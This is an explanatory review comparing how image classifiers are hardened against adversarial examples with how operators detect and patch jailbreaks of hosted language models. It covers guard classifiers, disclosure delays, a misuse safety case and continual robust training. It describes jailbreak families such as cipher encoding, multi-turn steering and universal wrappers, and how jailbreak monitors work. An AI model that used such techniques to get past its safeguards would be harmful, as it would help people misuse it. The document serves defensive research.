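# Patching jailbreaks in deployed language models: lessons from updating image classifiers against new attacks

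## What is being patched, and how alike are the two problems?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", to a picture. A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a user's prompt. Companies deploy both with defences against people who want them to misbehave, but eventually someone finds an attack that the defences miss. The operator then has to patch the system, which means changing it after deployment so that the new attack stops working. Computer vision researchers study this work as continual adaptive robustness, in which a defence should be somewhat robust to each new attack immediately and recover full robustness within a set time. Language model developers study a closely related problem called rapid response, in which a defender tries to block a new kind of attack after seeing a handful of examples. Whether results from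 the first field can help in the second depends on what each defender is repairing and what they have to repair it with.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often in a way people would not notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. According to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two look the same to a person.

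The noise looks random, but Goodfellow and his co-authors computed it from the classifier itself:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights (its internal numbers) and J the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓ J to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the answer worse, then moves every value by the same small step ε in that direction. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

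Changes that small can matter because they add up across many input values. Take a simple linear model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average weight has size m, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. The shift grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. They also noted that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others with a different design, so an attacker does not always need access to the target. OpenAI describes adversarial images that still fooled a classifier after they were printed and photographed with a phone, so that it labelled a washer a "safe".

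Researchers studying defences need to specify exactly which alterations count, and they usually do so with a perturbation limit. The ℓ∞ ball around an image contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a set amount, commonly 8/255. The ℓ2 ball contains every image for which the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences is within a set radius, commonly 0.5 for small images. An advantage of both limits is that the correct label cannot plausibly change within them.

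Many alterations that people barely notice fall outside both. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack, usually called StAdv, that shifts pixels to slightly different positions. On handwritten digits, it bends the strokes smoothly and leaves little visible noise. Moving a sharp black edge sideways by one pixel turns some white pixels black, which is a huge change by the ℓ∞ measure but almost invisible. Another attack, ReColor, shifts the colours of an image, and others imitate fog, snow or the artefacts of JPEG compression. An attack type is a family of attacks that share one way of altering the input.

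### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training: the developer trains the model on adversarial examples generated against it, with their correct labels. In the notation of Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

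where f is the model with weights θ, L its loss, and E an average over the training images x with their labels y. The inner part is the attacker's move: among all alterations δ in the permitted set S, find the one that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defender's: adjust the weights so that even this worst alteration does little damage. Training alternates between the two, with fresh adversarial examples made against the model as it currently stands. In the early experiments of Goodfellow and his co-authors, this cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

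However, the protection is mostly limited to the set S. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it got right, was 91.2%. It got 69.7% right under ℓ2 attack, but only 2.1% under StAdv, an attack that warps the pictures.

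### Jailbreaks, refusal training and guard classifiers

Refusal training gives language models a first layer of protection, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. Developers train the model to decline requests for content they consider dangerous, such as instructions for making a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Usually, the attacker wraps the forbidden request in additional text, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS. The early "Do Anything Now" prompt for ChatGPT was a universal jailbreak, since the same added text worked for many forbidden requests. Other jailbreaks work for only one or a few.

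Jailbreak techniques vary at least as much as attacks on images do. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) builds a test from six of them. One encodes the request in a cipher, another steers a conversation towards the forbidden topic over several turns, and a third fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which a model complies. None of these has anything like a perturbation limit, so an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt as long as the answer is still useful.

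Because refusal training alone proved easy to get around, companies added guard classifiers, which are separate models that read the input, the output or both and block what they classify as harmful. Some companies also run classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. With these defenses in place, a jailbreak has to get past several systems at once. Peng and colleagues concentrated on guards that read only the input, because these add little delay and let users see the model's answer as it is written.

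### Where a patch can go

An image classifier offers one obvious place for a repair, its own weights. The operator of a language model has more choice:

- The model's weights. Further training can teach the model to refuse the new jailbreak, but it changes the same system that writes everybody's harmless answers, so the developer has to retest all of it.
- The guard classifier. Peng and colleagues tried three versions of this repair. They retrained the guard on the new jailbreaks; they trained a small separate classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's content; and they put the five most similar known jailbreaks into the guard's own prompt as examples, which requires no retraining of the guard.
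- A text filter. In their version a language model writes search patterns and revises them until they catch the known jailbreaks and let a set of harmless prompts through.
- The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Peng and colleagues tested a close cousin, a piece of text that the system attaches to the end of each user's prompt to neutralise the attack.
- The account. An operator can ban a user whose logs show jailbreak attempts. CNAS also lists restricting access to people with verified identities and, at the far end, withdrawing the model from the public.

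A text filter is quick to change, but it matches surface wording, which an attacker can vary. New weights may block more variations of an attack but take longer to produce and check. Banning an account stops one person, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else.

### Why both fields turned to recovery

For most of its history, research on adversarial examples aimed at a classifier that would resist attack from the day of its release. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, measured how far that aim was from being met once the attacker could choose among attack types. They ran 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. For every attack they compared a classifier's accuracy with that of a model trained specifically against that attack, and called the result a competitiveness ratio:

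ratio = 100 × (accuracy of the defence on the attack) / (accuracy of the specialist on the attack)

The best defence averaged 67.76 across the attacks, about two thirds of the specialists' score. The highest score any defence got on its worst attack was 3.30.

That number is 3.3% of the specialist's accuracy, though later work often repeats it as an accuracy of 3.3%. Since no specialist can exceed 100%, the actual accuracy on that attack was at most 3.3% and probably lower. Every defence in the benchmark did worse on its worst attack than a program that gives every picture the same label, which would get 10% of CIFAR-10 right under any attack.

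Results have improved only in part since 2023. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested classifiers trained against a single attack type and found union accuracy between 0.10% and 1.31% over twelve types. Union accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right when the worst of several attacks is chosen for each input. An extra training penalty, meant to keep the model's output steady when the input changes, raised it to 8.36% at best, still below the frog program. Knowing the attacks beforehand makes a large difference. A model trained on four attack types at once reached 37.4% union accuracy over those four. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 21 types and got about 52% on CIFAR-10, but this was a weighted average over the attacks, which can hide a type that nearly always succeeds. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still puts worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first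 among the field's open gaps.

If no single model holds up against attacks its developers did not foresee, it makes sense to ask what happens after an attack succeeds. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that the standard definition of robustness did not cover this. Under that definition, the defender loses as soon as the error passes a threshold, and can then only start again with another defence. They proposed judging a defence partly by how fast it recovers, and named jailbreaks as one application.

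Peng and colleagues made a similar argument for language models, drawing on the experience with vision. They observed that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, and they feared a repeat of computer vision, where a decade of papers had brought little progress. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and adapting quickly. Later results give them some support, though static defences have done better than their pessimism might suggest. According to CNAS, in results from January 2026, attackers who spent more than 1,700 hours on a set of Anthropic's defences found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The second result does not contradict the first, because the systems came from different companies, but an operator could hardly plan on never needing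 a patch.

Relying on recovery means that the first attackers get through. That may be tolerable when a successful attack yields one mislabelled picture or one offensive paragraph, but it is much less so when a single answer could enable a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the value of rapid response depends on how misuse happens.

### How the two problems differ

The comparison below sets the usual research setting for image classifiers beside a language model that a company hosts on its own servers.

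| | Image classifier | Hosted language model | Effect on the language problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender has once an attack is known | Usually the attack's formula, and so unlimited training examples | A few transcripts | Harder |
| What the attacker may change | A limited alteration that leaves the picture recognisable | Any wording, over any number of turns | Harder |
| The correct response | A fixed label | A judgement about harm | Harder |
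| Which inputs an attacker can exploit | Any image | Requests the safeguards should block | Easier |
| What the patch usually changes | The classifier itself | Often a separate guard | Easier |
| Measures against the attacker | Outside the usual research setting | Logs, bans, identity checks | Easier |

The gap in the first row owes as much to how researchers set up the problem as to any property of pictures or text. Continual adaptive robustness assumes that the defender learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper, and can then run it on training images whose labels are already known. Dai and colleagues describe this as a simplification of a harder problem, in which the defender sees only altered images that arrive during use. Those images come without labels or clean originals, there may be few of them, and an attacker could plant misleading ones to spoil the update.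 A language model developer reading logs is in a position much more like this harder problem. However, some jailbreaks are published algorithms that a developer can run at will, much as the simplified version assumes. Where only transcripts exist, developers can use proliferation, in which a language model generates many variants of an observed jailbreak for use as training data, but these variants may not match what the attacker does next.

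The deeper difficulty is probably the lack of a fixed correct answer. A warped image of a panda still shows a panda, so the vision defender knows the right label for every adversarial example. But whether an answer about chemistry or computer security is harmful depends on its detail and on where the developer draws the line. Peng and colleagues had to use another language model to judge which attacks had succeeded, so any errors it makes affect the measured attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, argues more generally that problems in this area are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones about small perturbations. A general-purpose model has no single task that a defender could make sure it performs correctly.

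In one respect, though, a language model defender has less to protect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that any image can be attacked, whereas a jailbreak by definition involves a request for objectionable content. The guard still has to check every other prompt, such as one asking for a soup recipe, and if it generalizes too broadly from a new jailbreak, it will block harmless requests too, a fault known as over-refusal.

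A separate guard also lets the operator retrain, test and, if necessary, withdraw a patch without changing the model that writes the answers. But the guard has much the same problem as an image classifier, because it is also a classifier that learns from examples. It can miss an attack type that was not in its training data, and a hurried update might weaken it against older ones. The image results are therefore most likely to carry over to the guard, and a fair comparison is between an image classifier and the guard, leaving out the chatbot.

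A developer's ability to keep logs and ban users depends more on hosting the model than on whether it is a language model. A company that serves an image classifier over the internet could also keep logs and close accounts, but a classifier inside a car has no user account to close. A developer who has publicly released a language model's weights loses most of the advantages in the table, because users can run the old version on their own machines without the guard.

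## How long is a deployed system exposed after a new attack appears?

The window of vulnerability runs from when attackers can first use a new attack to when a working patch is live. An operator can retrain a guard or close an account only after learning that something has gone wrong. Vision researchers have defined precisely how quickly a defender should recover, but they usually measure from when the defender learns of the attack. With jailbreaks, much of the window may already have passed by then.

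### How vision research defines recovery

The 2024 paper *Position*, which introduced continual adaptive robustness, first defines a more demanding goal called adversarial resilience. Suppose that attackers gain a new attack type at time t′. If the loss simply counts the share of inputs the model gets wrong, a resilient defence has to meet four conditions:

- At time t′, the error under older attacks is at most δ_known.
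- At time t′, the error under all attacks, including the new one, is at most δ_unknown, which is usually a larger number.
- By time t′ + Δt, the error under all attacks is back to at most δ_known.
- The error on unaltered inputs never exceeds a limit of its own.

The interval Δt is the grace period. For example, if δ_known = 0.5, δ_unknown = 0.7 and Δt = two days, the model is allowed to misclassify 70% of attacked images for two days after a new attack appears, and half of them the rest of the time. To meet this definition, a model needs both a quick patch and some resistance to attacks it was not trained against. A classifier trained only against ℓ2 attacks, like the one that Dai and colleagues tested against StAdv, would fail to meet it as soon as the new attack appeared.

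Continual adaptive robustness keeps the two thresholds and the grace period but changes what the defender knows. In the notation that Dai and colleagues used in 2025, each attack P has a time T(P) at which the defender discovers it. The set of known attacks at time t is

K(t) = { P : T(P) ≤ t }

and it can only grow. The loss of a model h at time t is

L(h, t) = E [ max over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ]

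Here P(x, y, h) is the altered image that attack P makes from image x with label y, and ℓ is the loss on that one image. The maximum picks the worst known attack for each image, so if ℓ counts errors, L is one minus the union accuracy. The model h_t in use at time t must then satisfy

L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_unknown, if the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago

L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_known, at all other times

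Two simple strategies show how the quantities trade off. A defender who retrains from scratch whenever K(t) grows needs a long grace period, while one who keeps a single general-purpose defence forever needs no time for updates but must accept a high δ_known.

Under resilience, the defender has only the attacked inputs that arrive during use, without the attack's formula. The grace period begins when attackers gain the attack, whereas under continual adaptive robustness it begins at T(P), when the defender finds out about it. In the 2025 version, an undiscovered attack is not in K(t) and adds nothing to the loss, so criminals could exploit a secret attack for a year and the defence could still meet the definition. The 2024 version is a little stricter because it holds the model to δ_unknown against attacks that only the attacker knows, but it doesn't limit how long an attack can remain undiscovered.

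*Position* gives three examples of how a new attack can be discovered, and the length of exposure differs greatly between them. If a research group publishes the attack, attackers and defenders learn of it at the same time, so exposure begins when the defender learns of the attack. If the company's own security team finds it first, the company may be able to patch the system before anyone uses the attack. If an adversary finds it and keeps it secret, the system is exposed before the defender knows the attack exists.

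Jailbreaks can arrive in all three ways. One that turns up in use is closer to the resilience problem, because nobody has marked it in the logs. But text gives the defender an advantage, because an analyst who has found a universal jailbreak can usually read the wrapper around the forbidden request and try it with other requests.

### The stages of the window

Before a patch can go live, someone has to notice the attack, reproduce it, build a fix and test it. The definition used for image classifiers covers only some of these steps.

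| Stage | What happens | Does the vision grace period cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in use | Attackers use the jailbreak without the operator's knowledge | No |
| Detection | A monitor, a user or an outside researcher brings it to the operator's attention | No, the clock starts at the end of this stage |
| Reproduction | Staff get the attack to work themselves, on other requests and in variants | Takes no time, because the defender has the formula |
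| Building the fix | Staff retrain the guard, write a filter or change the model | Yes |
| Testing | Staff check that the patch stops the attack and lets harmless prompts through | Yes, in principle |
| Release | The company's servers start running the patched version | Yes, in principle |

Vision experiments focus on building the fix, which can take far less training than the original model. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for the initial training. The rapid response experiments on language models begin at much the same point. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise jailbroken answers by analysing them after the user has received them, and their tests start with examples already available. Good results in either field are therefore weak evidence about the first two stages.

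Reproducing a reported attack can also delay a fix. CNAS proposes that the US government set up a standing process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, rate their severity and decide what to disclose. Without such a process, the parties may not agree on what the attack is, as when Anthropic said it had only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak reported in its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026.

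The time from report to fix varies widely. OpenAI says it took one business day to fix an attack reported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. That attack combined ordinary software flaws with the hijacking of an AI agent and worked about half the time, so it is better evidence of how fast the company can move than of how long a jailbreak takes to patch. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture in response to one universal jailbreak, because the flaw was too severe for a patch. During a repair of that size, an operator can shorten the exposure by banning accounts or restricting access.

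### How long jailbreaks have lasted

The most detailed record of jailbreaks in circulation covers only December 2022 to December 2023. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites during that period, and grouped those with similar wording into 131 families. Most families were small and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted between 68 and 280 days from first to last sighting. Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

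A prompt can stay on a website long after it has stopped working, so these figures do not measure the window directly. A better guide comes from the tests that Shen and colleagues ran on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success, 11 largest families | Success of the best prompt in those families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
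| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update made almost no difference, so a jailbreak that was already public in March probably kept working for at least three and a half months, and perhaps as long as eight, unless OpenAI blocked it some other way than through these updates.

Even after the November fix, the model remained exposed to some versions of the attack. The new version refused to answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the question came inside an old jailbreak, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect an undisclosed safeguard aimed at the jailbreak prompts themselves. When they put typing errors into 10% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

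Newer evidence suggests that old methods eventually become much less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that success generally fell on newer models. However, this comparison does not show when developers fixed the vulnerabilities, and a low success rate does not always indicate a fix, because some smaller models resisted only because they could not follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions.

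Publishing an attack does not guarantee a prompt fix either. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*, researchers found that a universal jailbreak still worked on several leading models months after its method had appeared on Reddit. When they notified the companies, some did not respond. In a case like this, others had already found the attack for the companies, and the delay came afterwards.

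Nobody outside the companies can say how long a deployed system typically stays exposed today. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call for an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, along with the number and severity of jailbreaks. Until then, the only public evidence is a few cases and the data from 2023, when safeguards were much weaker.

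### Finding a jailbreak sooner

Watching the places where people trade jailbreaks is the simplest way to find them, but it can leave a long delay. In the 2023 data, jailbreak families reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family, which Shen and colleagues called "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only public forums would have started on a fix more than three months late.

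The developer's own logs should give earlier warning, since every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through them. The difficulty is recognising an attack that looks unlike earlier ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, proposed looking for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording. Their active monitoring method has three steps:

1. An automatic filter picks out conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
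2. A language model splits the user's prompt into the forbidden request and the text wrapped around it.
3. The system puts ten other forbidden requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the same wrapper and sends them to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the wrapper as a universal jailbreak.

The method works because a universal jailbreak has to unlock many requests, however strange its wording. On data from 2023, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. It also caught some machine-generated attacks that a detector trained on earlier jailbreaks had missed. But it can raise an alarm only after a jailbreak has succeeded, and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts would mean 10,000 false alarms per million. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, and doubt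 that it is accurate enough to retrain a guard automatically.

The researchers handled more gradual change with a separate detector that reads prompts before they reach the model. They write that retraining a leading language model is so expensive that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, whereas an operator can update a small detector every week. A detector trained on one month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. One that retrained weekly on its own labels kept its miss rate to 0.3%, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The method would probably do worse in practice, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreak prompts came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a website, and because they assumed attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

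Outside researchers can find jailbreaks before criminals do, but the developer needs a way to hear from them. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. They expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same methods as malicious users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

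Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They may be right about the technical step, but developers still have to test and release a patch for a known class, and rebuilding a set of safeguards is a much larger job.

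Confidentiality agreements create a further delay for other companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require them for their bounties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to warn the rest, so the others may not learn of it when the first company does. Some secrecy is useful, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would give it to many more attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a practice from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw private for a few months but may tell every affected company. Anthropic already runs a more open scheme of this kind for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

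### When a window is tolerable

How much a delay matters depends partly on how fast the jailbreak spreads. Consider an illustrative case in which people use a new jailbreak at a rate of once a day at first, and the rate doubles every two days. The total number of uses in a window of W days is

uses = (2 / ln 2) × (2^(W/2) − 1)

This gives attackers about 3 uses in a 2-day window and about 43 in an 8-day window, which is about fifteen times as many uses in a window four times as long.

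Suppose the 8 days consist of 7 days before anyone notices the attack and 1 day to build and release a patch. Halving the patch time reduces the total from 43 uses to about 36, while halving the detection time reduces it to about 11. Faster training therefore has a limited effect if detection is the longest stage.

Real jailbreaks may not spread like this. A group that keeps its method secret may use it at a steady rate for months, while a prompt posted on a popular website could spread faster and then level off. One of CNAS's four measures of severity is diffusion, which ranges from an attack that only one sophisticated team can carry out to a prompt that anyone can copy.

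The number of uses is still a poor guide to harm unless we know what each use achieves. Peng and colleagues distinguish between harms that require sustained use of a jailbroken model and those that need only a few exchanges. If a dangerous project takes a month of questions, none of the 43 uses in the example can complete it before the patch arrives on day 8. If one answer is enough, even the 2-day window allows about three disasters. Rapid response therefore works much better against the first kind of harm than the second. Peng and colleagues add that a developer may get useful warning if people try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

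Universal jailbreaks are particularly worrying when an attacker has a long project, because they keep working from one request to the next. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes them as a recipe for consistently extracting accurate, harmful information, rather than a single toxic reply. A patch partway through such a project can help a lot, because it cuts off the answers the attacker still needs.

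Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned this reasoning into a quantitative model. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the model to refuse, runs guard classifiers, checks identities, bans accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the guards on newly discovered jailbreaks.

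The model estimates yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to work on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after working for time t. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each request take longer. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them. With invented numbers, 100 requests at 5 a day would take 20 days without safeguards, and 80 days if evading the safeguards takes another 60. Some people would give up before then. The developer estimates E(r) by paying a red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests.

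A universal jailbreak removes most of that extra time at once. To see how quickly the risk would grow, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who start their projects at random times, then made all the safeguards fail on a chosen day. People who were partway through kept their progress and continued at the speed an unprotected model would allow. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit. The developer in the safety case promises to correct the problem within one month of seeing the risk rise, if necessary by restricting access to the model, which Clymer and colleagues therefore consider soon enough.

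The difference between those figures leaves about two months for detection. A jailbreak kept as private as the "Anarchy" prompts were in 2023 could take all of that time to detect, unless the developer found it through its logs or red team. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team searching throughout the deployment, including on social media and black markets.

When a developer tests its patching process, a red-team member who finds a universal jailbreak could get through the entire list of harmful requests before the next daily update, while a real novice might need only a few answers that day. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to show how well patching works, the developer can make several variations of one jailbreak and give each to a different tester.

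Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and the model a toy with highly uncertain settings. The model assumes that the release of a jailbreak does not change how many people attempt harm or when they start, which looks especially optimistic. A well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk could then reach the limit in less than three months.

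The safety case also assumes that any serious attempt takes at least two weeks. If a universal jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month would be far too slow, and Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could update its safeguards in time. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. A developer would have to either rely on safeguards that stop the first attempt or withhold the dangerous capability from the general public.

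## How can an image classifier learn a new attack without losing robustness to old ones?

A daily update is of limited use if each new version of a model is vulnerable to attacks that the previous version could withstand. Image classifiers easily lose robustness in this way, which researchers call forgetting. When a developer trains a robust classifier further on a new attack type, the training changes the same weights that protected it against older attacks, and the new examples do nothing to preserve that protection. Retraining from scratch on every known attack avoids forgetting but can take days, which may be longer than the grace period. In their 2025 study of evolving attacks, Dai and colleagues looked for an update that takes hours and causes little forgetting.

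### Continual robust training

The researchers' method, continual robust training, has two stages. Before deployment, the developer runs ordinary adversarial training against the attacks it already knows. When a new attack appears, the developer fine-tunes the deployed model, training it further for a short time and in small steps. In these experiments, fine-tuning adjusted the weights at a hundredth of the rate used at the start of the initial training. The developer repeats the second stage for each new attack, starting from the latest version of the model.

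During fine-tuning, the developer has to decide which attack to run on which training images. Dai and colleagues compared three options:

- Newest only. The developer runs the new attack on every image, and the old attacks drop out of training.
- Worst case. The developer runs every known attack on every image and trains on whichever altered copy gives the highest loss. This aims directly at union accuracy, but each update takes longer as the list of attacks grows.
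- Sampling by current error. The developer runs one attack on each batch of images, choosing it at random but favouring attacks that the model currently handles badly.

The second and third options are forms of replay, because they mix old attacks in with the new one. Someone defending an image classifier can always do this, since they keep the formula for each old attack.

The sampling rule comes from Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. In the general form that Dai and colleagues use, it is

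probability of choosing attack P = err(P) / (sum of err(Q) over all known attacks Q)

where err(P) is a running average of the model's error on the batches that used attack P. If the model currently gets 60% of warped images wrong and 30% of ℓ2 images wrong, warping will get twice as many batches. The shares even out as the model improves on warping. The rule costs almost nothing, since the training run produces the error figures anyway.

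Croce and Hein designed it for the narrower problem of making a classifier robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, where the size of an ℓ1 change is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. They could leave ℓ2 out of the training. If a classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane that misses both the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball around an image, it also misses every point between the two balls. With the limits they chose, that region contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.62, and they only needed a radius of 0.5. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but leaving out ℓ2 still worked in practice. Three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images raised a small network's union accuracy over the three attacks from 7.7% to 42.2%. Worst-case training reached the same figure but took almost three times as long per pass. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a single pass raised one network's union accuracy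 from 0.0% to 21.7%.

Warping and recolouring do not lie between two other attacks in this way. Dai and colleagues could therefore use the same sampling rule, but their defender has to train the classifier on every attack type it should resist.

### The theorem and the penalty

Replay trains the model on old attacks again during an update. Dai and colleagues also wanted to make the model less prone to forgetting them, and their approach uses the model's logits. A logit is the raw score that the classifier's last layer gives each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes, so it produces ten logits for each picture. An attack succeeds when it changes the logits so that a wrong class has the highest one.

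Let h(x) be the list of logits for image x, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the sets of images that two attacks can make from x. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's average loss under each attack, with L₁ the larger. The theorem states that, for n randomly drawn images and with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in C₁(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ + max over x′ in C₂(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ ] + D

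The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. M₁ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, and D is a margin for sampling error. The gap in loss between the two attacks cannot be much larger than the sum of the distances each attack can move the logits.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The average gap on the n sampled images is close to the true average gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, gives the margin D = M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), where M₂ is the largest value the loss can take.
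2. For each image, take the most damaging version under each attack. Their losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between their logits.
3. That distance cannot exceed the length of a detour through the logits of the unaltered image. Replacing each leg of the detour with the longest one its attack can produce gives the bound.

The margin in the first step should probably be twice as large, because the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂. The change matters little, since D shrinks towards zero as n grows.

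Suppose that M₁ is 1 and that the attacks can move the logits by 3 and 2 units on average. The gap in loss is then at most 5, plus the margin. If training halves both distances, the ceiling falls to 2.5. Now let the first attack be an old one and the second a new one that the model has just learned to resist. If neither can move the logits far, the loss under the old attack cannot be much higher than the loss under the new one. Dai and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance:

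R(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

total loss = adversarial training loss + λ × R(h)

Here m is the number of training images, C is the attack in use at the time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this adversarial ℓ2 regularisation. The "ℓ2" refers to distance between logits, so a developer can use the penalty with any attack type, including warping. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so they approximated it with one optimisation step, but used ten to generate the adversarial examples. They used the penalty in both stages, with λ = 1 in the initial CIFAR-10 training and 0.5 in the updates.

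The penalty R(h) does not include the correct label y, so it rewards stable outputs whether or not they are right. A classifier that gave every image the same logits would have a penalty of zero. Too large a λ would therefore push the classifier towards ignoring the image.

The theorem is a good reason to try the penalty but does not guarantee that it will work. It compares two attacks on one model, whereas forgetting is a difference between the model before and after an update, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The bound also applies only to losses that change smoothly with the logits, which excludes accuracy because a tiny change in the logits can change which class ranks first. In a direct check, Dai and colleagues tracked a classifier through 25 passes of fine-tuning on warped images. The gap between its loss on attacked and unaltered images rose along with the logit distance, and the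 penalty kept both lower. The loss under the worse of the two attacks rose during fine-tuning without the penalty and fell with it.

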